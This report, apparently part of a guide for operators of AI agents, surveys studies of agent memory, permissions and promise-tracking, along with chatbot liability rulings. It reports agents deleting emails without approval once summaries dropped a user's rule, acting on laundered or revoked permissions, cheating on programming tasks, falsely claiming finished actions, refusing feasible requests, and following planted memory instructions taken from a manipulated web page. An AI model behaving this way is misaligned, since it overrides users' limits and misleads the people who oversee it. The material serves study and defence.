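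The links between steps matter most when something goes wrong. In Shah and Kathrotia's test with planted faults, a log of tool calls revealed 17 per cent of the violations, while records of every step revealed 98 per cent. The full records also identified the step where the fault began in 98 per cent of the faulty runs, compared with 48 per cent when the links from each piece of text to its sources were removed. Shah and Kathrotia designed both the faults and the records, so an operator should expect such records to work less well in real incidents.

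### Rules that summaries leave out

In February 2026 an email agent deleted over 200 messages that its owner had only asked it to review. According to Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol's *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026), the owner had told the agent to confirm before acting, but the harness dropped that instruction when it condensed the conversation.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. Once the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, a model summarised it, and a scripted message such as "continue" followed. Before the summary, the agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions. Afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction. When the researchers repeated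 the instruction after the summary, the agent still deleted emails without approval in 13 sessions, so the missing instruction was not the only cause.

The finding that summaries kept only 17 per cent of users' limits on average also comes from this study. It is based mostly on open models, and on limits that the researchers had inserted into long conversations about other things. Losses in real work seem to be smaller. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 44 recorded sessions between programmers and coding agents, and found that 81 per cent of the users' 269 requirements survived the next summary. Summaries dropped only 6 per cent of the requirements about what to build, but 36 per cent of the instructions about how to work and 37 per cent of the instructions about what to leave alone. Alice's rule is of a kind that summaries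 dropped more often.

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it doesn't need the rules for that. They also ran newer models on long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. The first summary omitted about one of the three rules on average, and the tenth omitted about two, because each summary drew on the previous one. This happened even though the instructions for writing the summary explicitly asked the model to keep constraints. Models differed widely. Claude Opus 4.6 lost about half a rule per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex lost 2.7 of the three. But cheating in these runs began before the first summary, so the lost rules do not explain it.

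Summarising more often did not measurably lower the scores of the two models with the largest context windows, since an agent can reread its own files to see how far it has got. An operator who monitors only the quality of the work may therefore not notice that the agent no longer remembers a rule.

The remedy is to keep the user's limits in a separate list and add them, word for word, after every summary. Wang and colleagues used software to extract the limits, and over 90 per cent of them survived. *Governance Decay* (2026) reports that a similar list cut violations from 50 per cent to zero, while the agent still completed 99 per cent of permitted actions. The list has to change when Alice changes her mind, but if updates arrive as text in the conversation, the model cannot reliably tell hers from an impostor's. The harness should therefore accept changes only through a channel where Alice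 has logged in.

### How a remark becomes a permission

Suppose the office agent reads an email in which Ben, a colleague, says that software subscriptions no longer need Alice's approval. The memory software stores "Software subscriptions do not need approval". Ben may be right, but he has no authority to change the rule, and the entry doesn't show that the claim came from him.

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, measured how often this happens. They wrote 350 pairs of conversations in which both versions contained the same claim and led to the same later task. In one version the user stated the claim, and in the other it came only from a source that could not authorise the action, such as a tool or the assistant. They tested seven models, each with seven sets of instructions for writing memories, most adapted from existing products. In 48 of the 49 combinations,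 at least some unauthorised claims were stored as entries that implied more authority than their source had. The remaining combination stored none of the unauthorised claims. Overall, 18 per cent of these claims gained authority when stored, 8 per cent kept their proper status and 74 per cent were not stored.

They then gave agents entries that no longer showed their source. The agents carried out 50 per cent of the unauthorised actions and 49 per cent of the authorised ones, so they could not tell the two apart. Naming the source in the entry's text lowered the rate for unauthorised actions only to 41 per cent. Adding a correct label for what the entry could authorise lowered it to 3 per cent. When software assigned the labels automatically in a test of the whole process, unauthorised actions fell from 59 in 350 to none, and the agent completed as many legitimate tasks as before.

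Memory software also removes expressions of doubt from what it stores. In *Manufactured Confidence* (2026), in at least four of five phrasings with each of four models, it turned a remark that someone was "reportedly an admin" into a statement that the person was an admin. A store that kept the original words preserved the doubt, but agents do not always act on it. A Claude Sonnet model usually pointed out that nobody had verified the claim and then granted the request anyway.

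### Permissions that have lapsed

Cerruti and colleagues tested what happens when permissions change over time. One model, the writer, read an organisation's messages in instalments and kept a memory of who could do what. A second model, the executor, later received a request and that memory, but not the messages. The researchers used a hidden ledger to calculate what the organisation had actually permitted. The requests came in pairs that differed in a single detail, which made one permitted and the other not.

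In one case an approver let a buyer order lunches and coffee from a caterer for up to $6,000, and later limited the permission to lunches. A purchasing record, which had no authority to change anything, then listed the caterer under "lunches and reception refreshments". The writer added refreshments to the permission in memory, which then allowed a $6,000 order that the approver had ruled out.

When the writer read all the messages at once and stored the permissions as structured records, executors carried out less than 1 per cent of the unauthorised requests. When the writer updated its records one instalment at a time, as a working agent would, executors carried out an average of 28 per cent across purchasing, security and finance, and 46 per cent in finance alone. Some errors arose in the same way as the caterer's, and others because the memory software rejected a badly formatted update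 and kept the old permission. An operator should therefore log failed updates as well as successful ones.

Rebuilding the memory from the original messages after every three instalments reduced the average to 4 per cent, but required reading up to three times as much text. The timing of the rebuild matters. In one purchasing test, the rate was 2.5 per cent when the rebuild came after the last misleading messages and 48 per cent when two ordinary updates followed the rebuild. Deleting every permission that cited an unauthorised source cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 per cent, but it also cut legitimate ones from 93 to 53 per cent, partly because it removed valid permissions that also cited a colleague.

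The work log can become a source of false permissions. Cerruti and colleagues added a line about each of the executor's decisions to the messages that the writers read. The writers created 171 permission records that cited only these lines, compared with four when the lines had neutral content. If the agent pays the rent once by mistake, its memory software may treat the log entry as proof that the agent is allowed to pay it. An operator can let the agent read its log, but should bar memory software from using the log as a source of permission.

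An agent may still follow a withdrawn policy even when its memory records the withdrawal correctly. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave five widely used memory systems an old policy and its replacement. Several of these systems keep withdrawn entries and mark them as invalid, which is good for auditing. But two of them returned the withdrawn policy in every test and ranked it above its replacement, though one did so only after the researchers had switched off its default filter. Agents then took the forbidden action in 43 per cent of 1,620 trials. Telling them to disregard outdated policies lowered this only to 37 per cent, because nothing in the text showed which policy was outdated. When the search left out entries marked as invalid, the figure was zero.

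That filter works only if the store has marked the entry. When the withdrawal appeared only in ordinary prose, as Alice's did, three of the systems never recorded it, one recorded it in four of nine cases, and another in six of nine. One of those last two did not pass the mark on to the application.

Correcting the entry does not stop work the agent has already started. If it handed the April rent payment to a subagent before Alice wrote, the subagent may still pay after the exception has ended. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) treats a withdrawal as complete only when no delegated or unfinished job can still use the old permission. A permission can also become unsafe without anybody withdrawing it. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) describes agents that reuse a genuine approval after circumstances have changed instead of asking again. If the landlord's bank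 account changes, Alice's exception should not cover the new one, so the entry should name the account it covers.

Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping authorisations outside the model's input. This is clearly right for a payment limit. If the harness checks every payment against a rule that only Alice can edit, a faulty memory may waste her time but cannot cause a payment over the limit.

### Whether the entry caused the payment

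Three facts about the April payment need separate evidence. A saved version of the store from that day will show whether it held the exception; the agent's own message that it has updated its memory is not enough. The search record and the saved input will show whether the harness retrieved the exception and put it into the model's input. The third fact, that the exception affected the payment, does not follow from the other two. The agent might have ignored the exception and paid because a calendar entry read "rent due".

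To find out, someone has to run the session again, changing only the memory and reusing the logged tool results so that no money moves. A model's output can vary, so each version needs several runs. If the agent pays in all ten runs with the original entry and asks Alice in all ten with a corrected one, the entry caused the payment. If it pays in all 20 runs, the operator should look for another cause.

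Cerruti and colleagues did this on a large scale. They took memories containing a false permission, replaced each with an exact record of the true permissions, and repeated the same requests. The executors carried out the unauthorised action in 99 per cent of trials with the false memory, but only once in 390 trials with the corrected one. Changing the executor made almost no difference, so the fault again lay in the memory.

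Replacing an entry is often a better test than deleting it. When Zhan and colleagues ran their agents without any memory, the agents took no unauthorised actions but completed none of the authorised tasks either, because the memory held a value they needed for both. Deleting the whole entry about the rent might remove the amount and the account number along with the exception. The agent would then be unable to pay, and the test would show nothing about the exception. A rerun also requires the same model, which the provider may have retired by the time anyone wants to run the test.

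### Planted memories

An outsider can plant a false entry without access to the memory store. Shah and Kathrotia describe a test in which a web agent read one manipulated product page, saved instructions from it, and later followed them on other websites. The log of the harmful session may look normal, since the manipulated page appears only in the log of an earlier one.

An entry's source is the best clue to whether it was planted, provided that the harness records the source. A page can include a line falsely attributed to Alice, and in one study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, a single planted line usually defeated a simple check of sources. The harness should therefore take the source from its own record of the tool call that fetched the page. Once someone has identified a planted entry, they can use the same records to find every other entry derived from it and every session that retrieved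 it.

Checking sources would not catch the lapsed exception, because it really did come from Alice. Shen and colleagues make the same point about withdrawn policies in general. Only checking that the entry is still valid when the harness reads it would catch the problem.

### Versions and rollback

If software overwrites an entry in an agent's memory, nobody can later establish what the memory held before the change. Version control avoids this by keeping every earlier state. In *ChronoMem*, Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026) added version control to an open-source agent framework from Google. Each time the agent writes to memory, their software logs the change, saves a copy of the whole memory and writes a short description of what changed. To roll back, it loads an earlier copy as the current version.

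Users can ask for a rollback in ordinary language, such as "undo the update about the rent". The software compares the request with its descriptions of the changes and picks a version. It chose exactly the right one in 21 per cent of cases on one test and 33 per cent on another. An operator should choose the version by its number or date instead, and check what will change before confirming.

Restoring an earlier version of the memory store works better than telling the agent to ignore what it has learned since. On questions about the earlier state, a small Llama model scored 36 per cent after a rollback and 2 per cent when it was only told to disregard later information. Searching the memory for relevant passages, without a rollback, gave 29 per cent.

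A rollback restores only the memory store. It does not reverse the payment or recall an email sent to the landlord. Su and colleagues restore the whole store at once, so Alice would also lose every correct entry the agent had made after the restored version. Their software then deletes the later versions, which destroys the evidence of what the agent had in memory when it paid. It would be safer to add the restored copy as a new version and retain the faulty versions where the agent cannot access them, subject to the same rules on erasing personal data as the log.

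Traces can also survive a rollback elsewhere. ChronoMem updates any separate search index only after the rollback, and does not guarantee that the update succeeds. To save time, the computer running the model may also keep intermediate results from text it has already processed. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of seven families of open models in which stored results from an abandoned line of work changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, although the text was gone. Clearing the stored results solved the problem every time. A rollback record should therefore include the versions of the store, the conversation and the files that the operator restored, whether the intermediate results were cleared, and which outside actions remain in effect.

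### Recall over long histories

Several public tests measure how well agents recall long conversations. LoCoMo has 1,540 questions about conversations spread over many sessions. LongMemEval has 500. According to *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), the agent should decline to answer some of these because nobody stated the answer. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) notes that LongMemEval's histories run to about 115,000 tokens, while those in BEAM, a newer test, reach 10 million. The paper also objects that all these tests require answers to questions, whereas an agent has to act on the latest information.

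The strongest models now do very well on histories that fit into their context window. In *MemoryTax*, Peng (2026) asked 152 questions about one LoCoMo conversation. With Claude Opus 5.5, coding agents that searched the original text answered 97 to 99 per cent correctly. The same model scored 95 per cent when it received the whole conversation, 95 with the memory product Mem0 and 87 with Zep. Much of the coding agents' lead came from photo captions that the other methods did not receive. Each method was run only once, on this one conversation, so small differences mean little.

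Peng also had one model read a store that another had written. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45 per cent on a Zep store written by the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, hardly better than GPT-4o-mini's own 43. A better model cannot recover what the model that wrote the store left out, which is a good reason to keep the original messages even when the agent normally works from a condensed store.

An agent can also answer correctly with a poor memory store. *DyadMem*, by Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), scores 20 models separately on storing, updating and retrieving memories and on answering questions. Given the right memories, the models answered 79 to 96 per cent of questions correctly. When they had to build and search their own stores, open models averaged 48 per cent and proprietary ones 57. The two groups had captured only 15 and 18 per cent, respectively, of the memories annotators thought worth storing,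 and around four in five of their deletions were wrong. The best performer, Kimi-K3, answered 75 per cent correctly although it captured only 19 per cent of these reference memories. About 8 per cent of its correct answers had no support in the entries it retrieved.

### Auditing a store by sampling

A firm can't reread every message its agent has received, but it can check a sample. Models leave out far more than they invent, so the auditor has to look for missing entries as well as wrong ones.

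1. Save a copy of the store and give its fingerprint to a witness before choosing the sample. Otherwise someone could correct the chosen entries first.
2. Check every entry that grants, limits or withdraws a permission. There are usually few of these, and an error in one can be expensive.
3. Draw a random sample of the other entries and trace each to its source. Compare the wording, including any conditions and doubts, and look for later messages that replaced it.
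4. Draw a random sample of messages from the log. A person should write down what the agent ought to have remembered from each, without looking at the store, and then search for it there.
5. Draw a sample of deletions, merges and failed writes, and check whether the store lost anything that was still valid.
6. For each serious error, find the sessions that retrieved the entry and the actions that followed, and rerun those where the cause matters.

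The sample size depends on how many errors the firm can tolerate. If a share *p* of the entries is wrong, the chance that *n* randomly chosen entries are all correct is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 5 per cent and *n* is 59, that chance is just under 5 per cent. So if the auditor checks 59 entries and finds no errors, the firm can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one entry in 20 is wrong. The calculation does not cover missing entries, so the auditor needs a separate sample of messages to check for those.

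## Checking a promise at the moment it is made

A memory store can hold Alice's payment rule word for word and still not record what the agent has promised her. During the review, the agent wrote to her, "I will send you the payment schedule once the review is complete." Software can check part of that promise as soon as the agent makes it, before anyone knows whether the schedule will arrive. To do so, it first has to turn the sentence into data.

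### The parts of a promise

Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, defined a commitment as a relation with four parts: a debtor, a creditor, the group whose rules apply to them, and the condition that the debtor has to bring about. Singh left out time for simplicity, and treated release as something people do to a commitment rather than as a part of it. Singh's later lecture slides, *Service-Oriented Computing* (2019), add a condition that has to hold before the debtor must act, as when a buyer commits to pay once the goods arrive. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, build on this work and use six parts:

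*c* = ⟨*x*, *y*, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩

Debtor *x* owes creditor *y* the action α once condition φ holds, within the time window δ, unless ρ releases the debtor. The agent's promise to Alice looks like this:

| Field | The promise to Alice |
|---|---|
| Debtor (*x*) | The office agent, acting for the firm |
| Creditor (*y*) | Alice |
| Condition (φ) | The review of all 40 contracts is complete |
| Action (α) | Send Alice the payment schedule |
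| Time window (δ) | None stated; the firm's default is one working day after the condition holds |
| Release (ρ) | Alice tells the agent she no longer needs it |

Filling in the fields reveals that the agent gave no deadline. Without the firm's default deadline, nobody could ever show that the schedule was late.

The promise should also be worded to specify exactly what the agent will do. Singh points out that making the sky green and making it appear green to the creditor are different commitments. Likewise, the work log can show that the agent sent Alice a schedule but not that it arrived, so the promise should state whether the agent will only send the schedule or also make sure she receives it.

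### Why nobody has to know what the agent intended

Earlier AI research often treated a commitment as an agent sticking to its own intentions, which no one could establish from a log. Singh treats it as an obligation that one party, the debtor, owes another, and judges whether the debtor has met it by what happens in the world.

In Singh's example, a professor posts a letter offering a student a research job. The professor is committed once the letter is posted, even though the student has not read it and may decline. Anyone who produces the letter can prove the commitment existed. If the letter is lost, the professor can escape the commitment, but only because nobody else knows about it.

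Singh was arguing against Cristiano Castelfranchi, who also required that the creditor want the thing promised and that both sides know this. Singh replied that a creditor who doesn't want it can release the debtor, so the definition needn't include the creditor's wishes. Singh's version is much more practical for an agent's promises, because the agent's message to Alice serves the same purpose as the letter, and she can rely on its text without a theory of what goes on inside a language model.

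### Can the agent do it, and has it arranged to?

Tang and colleagues ask whether the agent could have kept its promise. They look at a single turn, meaning everything the agent does between receiving a message and handing control back. An agent that says "I'll remind you tomorrow" may not run again until the user next writes, in which case it won't send the reminder.

Whether an agent can keep a promise depends on its tools and on whether its deployment lets it act after the turn ends, schedule later actions, keep memories between sessions, and hand work to people. Tang and colleagues call a promise empty if no combination of these tools and abilities would let the agent keep it in time. A promise to email a summary is empty if the agent has no email tool. So is "a colleague will call you back" if the agent cannot pass the request to a colleague.

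If the agent does have the means, it still has to use them. A promised reminder is backed if the agent calls the reminder tool in the same turn, and unbacked if it only writes the sentence. An agent can also skip the promise and report that the reminder is already set when no tool call set it, which is a false claim of completed action. (Agents make similar false claims about long jobs, where finding them means comparing a whole report with the log.)

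Suppose Alice writes, "Remind me at nine tomorrow to call the supplier."

| The agent's reply | If it has no scheduler | If it has a scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| "I'll remind you at nine," with no tool call | Empty promise | Unbacked promise |
| "I'll remind you at nine," after calling the scheduler | Cannot occur | Backed promise |
| "Done, your reminder is set," with no tool call | False claim | False claim |
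| "I can't set reminders, but your phone can" | Honest refusal | Needless refusal |

The operator can assign each of these labels without waiting until nine tomorrow. A broken promise shows up only when the promised time comes, but the operator can find an empty one while testing the agent, before any customer has relied on it.

Whether the agent can keep its promise to send Alice a payment schedule depends partly on the harness. If the agent keeps working after it replies to her, it can finish the review and send the schedule in the same run. If the harness stops the agent after each reply until somebody writes again, the agent needs a scheduler to resume the work on its own. Even if it has one, nothing backs the promise unless the agent calls the scheduler.

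### What the models promised

Tang and colleagues wrote or collected 293 requests that a model might answer with a promise to remind the user of something, watch for an event, arrange for a person to call, deliver something later, or remember a fact for next time. They gave these requests to four open-weight models of 8 to 14 billion parameters (Gemma 4, Llama 3.1, Qwen3.5 and Ministral 3), and separately to OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which they treat as a frontier model.

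Each model worked in five setups. One had no tools, and another had basic tools such as a clock and a document search. The other three each added a scheduler, a memory store or a way to pass requests to human staff. In half the runs, the instructions stated what the agent could do after the turn. The model played a general assistant in some runs and a utility company's support agent in others. The runs produced 23,440 responses from the open models and 5,860 from GPT-6.1 Sol.

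With no tools and no information about the deployment, the open models playing the general assistant failed in 45.9 per cent of responses, making empty promises in 37.2 per cent and false claims in 8.7 per cent. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4 per cent. Its rate was low mostly because it openly declined, and it made no false claims in any setup.

The open models' failure rate fell to 14.8 per cent with a scheduler, but only to 28.8 per cent with a memory store. Each tool helped only with the kind of promise it let the models keep, so a model with a scheduler still promised to send emails. In about one response in ten, models with the memory store falsely claimed to have saved something.

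Models that were more cautious without tools were not better at using them. Llama failed in half its responses without tools, but called the scheduler in 77 per cent of responses when it had one. Gemma and Qwen failed less often without tools, but with a scheduler they refused 9 and 15 per cent, respectively, of the requests they could have met.

The open models failed less often as support agents than as general assistants, in 30.6 per cent of responses without tools. But 27 per cent of the promises they made as support agents committed a colleague or a team to act, compared with 1 per cent for the general assistant. A company that uses an agent to speak for it should therefore check especially carefully any promises made on behalf of its staff.

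Unbacked promises were rarer. With a scheduler available, the open models failed to make the tool call for 16.4 per cent of the promises that needed one. More than half of these failures came in replies that mainly asked the user for a missing detail, such as the time of the reminder. Excluding those replies, the figure was 7.6 per cent. Tang and colleagues conclude that this failure persists in every model, but the evidence for GPT-6.1 Sol is thin because its rate was only 1.2 per cent, with a margin of error that reaches zero.

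These rates apply to requests for later action, which used to be unusual. Tang and colleagues also examined 49,368 ChatGPT replies from 2023 and 2024, all from conversations in which it had no tools. After correcting for false alarms, they estimated about 0.4 empty promises per 1,000 replies. The benchmark figure also depends on the mix of requests. Just over half came from templates that the researchers wrote. Without tools, the open models failed on 52 per cent of these, against 26 per cent of requests taken from recorded commands to voice assistants.

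### Three fixes and what they cost

The easiest fix is to state the facts in the agent's instructions, for example that it runs only when the user writes. A stronger version also tells the agent never to promise a later action without scheduling it now, and to admit when no tool can do the job. A third fix is to run a checker on every finished reply and have the model rewrite any that fail.

A fix can also make an agent refuse work it could have done, so Tang and colleagues measured needless refusals as well as failures. The table gives the change for the open models in percentage points. Before any fix, these models failed in 45.9 per cent of responses without tools and 14.8 per cent with a scheduler, and they needlessly refused 6.9 per cent of the requests the scheduler could serve.

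| Fix | Failures, no tools | Failures, with a scheduler | Needless refusals, with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Add orders | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Telling an agent with no tools the facts of its situation is worthwhile, because it has no downside and cannot make the agent refuse to make a promise it could have kept. It did not help an agent with a scheduler, because telling a model that it will not run tomorrow does not make it call the tool that would wake it.

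Checking and rewriting looks best, but partly because the same checker that flagged the replies also scored the rewritten ones, so a rewrite that merely satisfied the checker would count as a success. It also did more harm where the agent had a memory store, raising needless refusals by 5 points. And a rewrite never adds the missing tool call, so Alice would get an honest message that no reminder exists but not the reminder she wanted. An operator could instead send an unbacked promise back to the agent and let it make the call before the reply goes out, but Tang and colleagues did not test this.

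### How reliable the checker is

The checker first uses a language model to extract the promises from a reply. The model isn't shown which tools the agent had, so this information can't influence what it finds. Fixed rules then compare each promise with the setup and the tool calls, and the language model handles the few cases that the rules don't cover. The model also answers five yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply declines the request, and ordinary code combines the results into one label.

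Two people labelled 300 of the open models' responses, with 100 labelled by both. Their agreement on those had a kappa of 0.94, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The checker's label matched the human label in 77 per cent of cases, a kappa of 0.70. It caught 92 per cent of the failures the people found, but they judged only 69 per cent of the replies it flagged to be failures. The rest were usually honest refusals or questions misclassified as empty promises. Tang and colleagues calculate that if every such disagreement counted against the checker, the open models' failure rate would fall from 45.9 per cent to no lower than 31.5 per cent.

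GPT-6.1 Sol was the language model inside the checker, so it judged its own replies. The human labels cover only the open models, so no human checked the 4.4 per cent figure. However, favouritism would have to be extreme to explain the whole gap. If GPT-6.1 Sol had really failed in 31.5 per cent of responses, it would have missed about six out of seven of its own failures. The comparison is good evidence that GPT-6.1 Sol did much better, but the exact figure is less certain.

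The checker also accepts any call to the right kind of tool. If the agent promises Alice a reminder at 9 a.m. and schedules it for 9 p.m., the checker still counts the promise as backed. An operator can make the check stricter by comparing the promised action and time window with the details of the tool call. The entry in the list of promises should therefore include the agent's exact words, the tool call that backs them and the tools the agent had at that moment, since its tools may change later.

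### When the operator has to pay

A chatbot's promise can cost its operator money even if the chatbot had no way to keep it. The best-known decision is the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim in British Columbia. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused the refund.

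Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission", and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. It found negligent misrepresentation because the airline owed its customer a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, and the customer suffered a loss by reasonably relying on the answer. The tribunal also found that customers did not have to check one part of the website against another.

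The tribunal awarded Moffatt damages of 650.88 Canadian dollars, the difference between the fares Moffatt paid and the reduced fares, or 812.02 with interest and fees. It did not find that the chatbot had made a contract, or order the airline to honour a promise. Honouring the chatbot's promise would have come to the same amount in this case, but it might not in others, because someone who has lost nothing by relying on a false statement has no damages to claim.

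In May 2026, a German court, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, reached a similar result on different legal grounds. It ruled against a cosmetic clinic whose chatbot had falsely described the clinic's two directors as medical specialists. The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously. The court answered that the clinic had enough control over the chatbot, as shown by the fact that it stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a keyword filter after a consumer association complained. The court treated the answers as the clinic's own conduct and banned the clinic from repeating them. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the ruling was not yet final in June, and the clinic could appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

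DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) presents the Canadian and German rulings as early signs that judges will hold chatbot statements to the same standards as other website content. But both cases concerned false information, and neither tribunal had to decide whether software can bind a company to a promise.

The Hangzhou Internet Court answered no to that question in December 2025, and neither side appealed. A general-purpose chat app had given a user wrong information about a university campus, insisted that it was right, and stated that the user would receive 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The user sued for 9,999 yuan. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), the court held that an AI system cannot declare a legal intention of its own, and that the company had not used the app to express one. It also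 held that the user could not reasonably rely on such a statement. The company had displayed prominent warnings about errors, and the user had proved no loss.

The two cases differ in their facts as well as their legal systems. Air Canada's chatbot was answering questions about fares on the airline's website, whereas the Chinese app would discuss anything, and the compensation it offered matched no company policy. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* distinguishes whether a chatbot had authority to change a contract from whether a customer reasonably relied on what it said. A company can win on the question of authority and still lose because the customer's reliance was reasonable. A firm that has its agent discuss prices with suppliers is closer to Air Canada's position than to the Chinese company's, and should expect to be held responsible for what the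 agent promises them.

The outcome may then depend on who kept the conversation. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. In a Dutch case, the record helped the company instead. Kifid (2026), a body that settles complaints about financial services, heard a complaint from a customer of the bank bunq. She had moved her money into a savings account at a chatbot's suggestion and then could not withdraw it freely. She claimed over 8,000 euros, arguing that the chatbot had not warned her of the limit on withdrawals. The chat log showed that the chatbot had told her, directly after making the suggestion, that she had two withdrawals left that month, and her claim for damages failed. The bank lost on a separate point because it lacked a record. It said it had answered her request for information about automated decisions in a password-protected email, but it could not show that she had received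 the password.

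## Following a promise until it is kept, released or broken

An agent may still let Alice down even if it can keep its promise and has made the tool call that backs it. It might forget the payment schedule, send it late, or drop the job because a colleague told it not to bother. To track what happens to the promise, the firm needs to keep its list of promises as a ledger that records each one's current state and the evidence for every change.

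### Seven states

| State | What puts the promise in this state | Evidence for the ledger entry |
|---|---|---|
| Open | The agent makes the promise | Its message to Alice, word for word |
| Due | The condition comes true | Log entries for the review of all 40 contracts |
| Kept | The agent sends the schedule in time | The mail server's record of the message and its attachment |
| Released | Alice, or someone entitled to act for her, lets the agent off | The message, with the sender's identity taken from the login |
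| Transferred | Someone else takes over the duty, or the right to receive the schedule | Acceptance by the new debtor and Alice's consent, or Alice's message naming the new recipient |
| Expired | Time runs out before the condition comes true | Records showing that the review was unfinished on the last possible date |
| Broken | The time window closes on a due promise that the agent has not kept | Proof that the promise was due, and a search of the mail server that finds no schedule |

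Software can work out many of these states from recorded events. *Tosca* (2017) describes Cupid, a language for writing rules that do this, and gives the example of a merchant who quotes a price. The customer has ten units of time to pay, and the merchant then has five to ship the goods. If the customer never pays, the merchant's commitment expires and nobody is at fault. If the customer pays and the merchant doesn't ship the goods in time, the merchant has violated the commitment.

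A ledger that confuses expired promises with broken ones will make an agent look better or worse than it is. In *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), any unresolved entry can expire when its deadline passes, so a missed deadline that nobody investigates could be recorded as "expired" instead of "broken". The promise to Alice sets no deadline for the review, so the firm should add one. Otherwise, the promise will stay open for ever if the firm abandons the review halfway.

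*Interaction-Oriented Software Engineering* (2012) lists five basic operations on a commitment: create, release, cancel, delegate and assign. Delegating changes who owes the promise, and assigning changes who is entitled to it. If the office agent asks a subagent to write the schedule, that does not delegate the promise, because Alice never agreed to look to the subagent for it. If the firm takes away the agent's access to email on Wednesday, the firm still owes Alice a schedule and has to find another way to send it. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) points out that withdrawing an agent's authority affects what it may do from then on but does not erase an obligation it has already created.

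### Why the agent's word should not close an entry

If the agent can mark its own promises as kept, the ledger is just another self-report. In *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, a completion message gives the other party something to check, and the entry closes only once that party has verified the evidence. Weak evidence doesn't prove that the promise was broken, either. If the mail server's records are unavailable on Thursday, the entry should stay as it is until someone can check them.

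*Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling* (2026) uses a separate status, "submitted", for work that awaits validation. This would be excessive for a one-line reminder but useful for a payment schedule, which Alice may want to read before she accepts it. *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) adds that evidence can become outdated. If the agent edits the schedule after software has checked it, somebody has to repeat the check.

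An agent can keep its promise and still fail at the task, because it may have promised the wrong thing. *GenCoord* (2026) therefore checks separately whether agents did what they promised and whether the task succeeded. If Alice asked for a schedule covering 40 contracts but should have asked for 45, the agent that sends one covering 40 has still kept its promise.

Closed entries should stay in the ledger, marked as closed, much as resolved commitments stay in an agent's memory store in *Memory That Looks Forward* (2026).

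### Who may release the agent

Suppose that Ben, who works with Alice, tells the agent not to bother with the schedule. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, call the right to cancel a promise "standing". The creditor, here Alice, has standing, and so does anyone she has named to decide or whom the operator's policy allows to release the promise. Standing does not depend on rank. Alice's manager has none by default, but Ben has it, even if he is a junior colleague, if Alice said, "Ask Ben while I'm away."

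If someone writes, "Alice told me she doesn't need it," that is evidence about what Alice wants, so the agent should ask her. "The review has been called off" is a factual claim that anyone may make, and the agent should check it. If Alice cancels and Ben then writes, "Go ahead after all," he is trying to undo her decision, and he needs standing to do that, just as he would to cancel.

The rule about managers is the most debatable part. In many firms a manager can cancel work that a subordinate requested, and the agent's time belongs to the firm, not to Alice. Where the operator had no policy, Wei and colleagues did not score the agent's response to a manager's direct cancellation or hint, because there was no single right answer. A firm should therefore decide in advance how the agent should respond in these cases and include this in its instructions.

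### Two opposite errors

To measure how well agents apply the rule, Wei and colleagues wrote 1,440 scripted episodes set in a company's chat channels. In each, someone asks a shared assistant to do something once a condition holds, such as booking a room when an agenda is final. The assistant's promise is always the same. In some episodes, somebody later tries to cancel it. After one or twenty further steps, an automated message announces that the condition holds. The episodes vary in who speaks, how they phrase it and whether the operator has a policy. The researchers used a quarter of the episodes to tune their prompts and report results for the other 1,080.

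An agent can wrongly carry out a promise after a valid release, or wrongly drop one because somebody with no right to cancel it said to. A test has to measure both errors, because an agent can avoid the first by obeying every cancellation and the second by never dropping a promise. The table gives the rates, in per cent, for six models with no policy in their instructions.

| Model | Acted after a valid release | Dropped it, without asking, after a message from someone without standing | Dropped it though nobody cancelled |
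|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67 | 18 | 8 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53 | 19 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 61 | 64 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 58 | 36 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4 | 64 | 31 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0 | 28 | 17 |

The last column is a baseline that counts promises the agent failed to carry out for other reasons. Llama's 61 per cent, for example, is no higher than its baseline, so it was mostly forgetting rather than obeying. Part of the baseline comes from a flaw in the test. One type of request asked the assistant to post an announcement without supplying the text, and some models reasonably asked for the text and never posted. All of GPT-6.1 Sol's 17 per cent comes from these requests.

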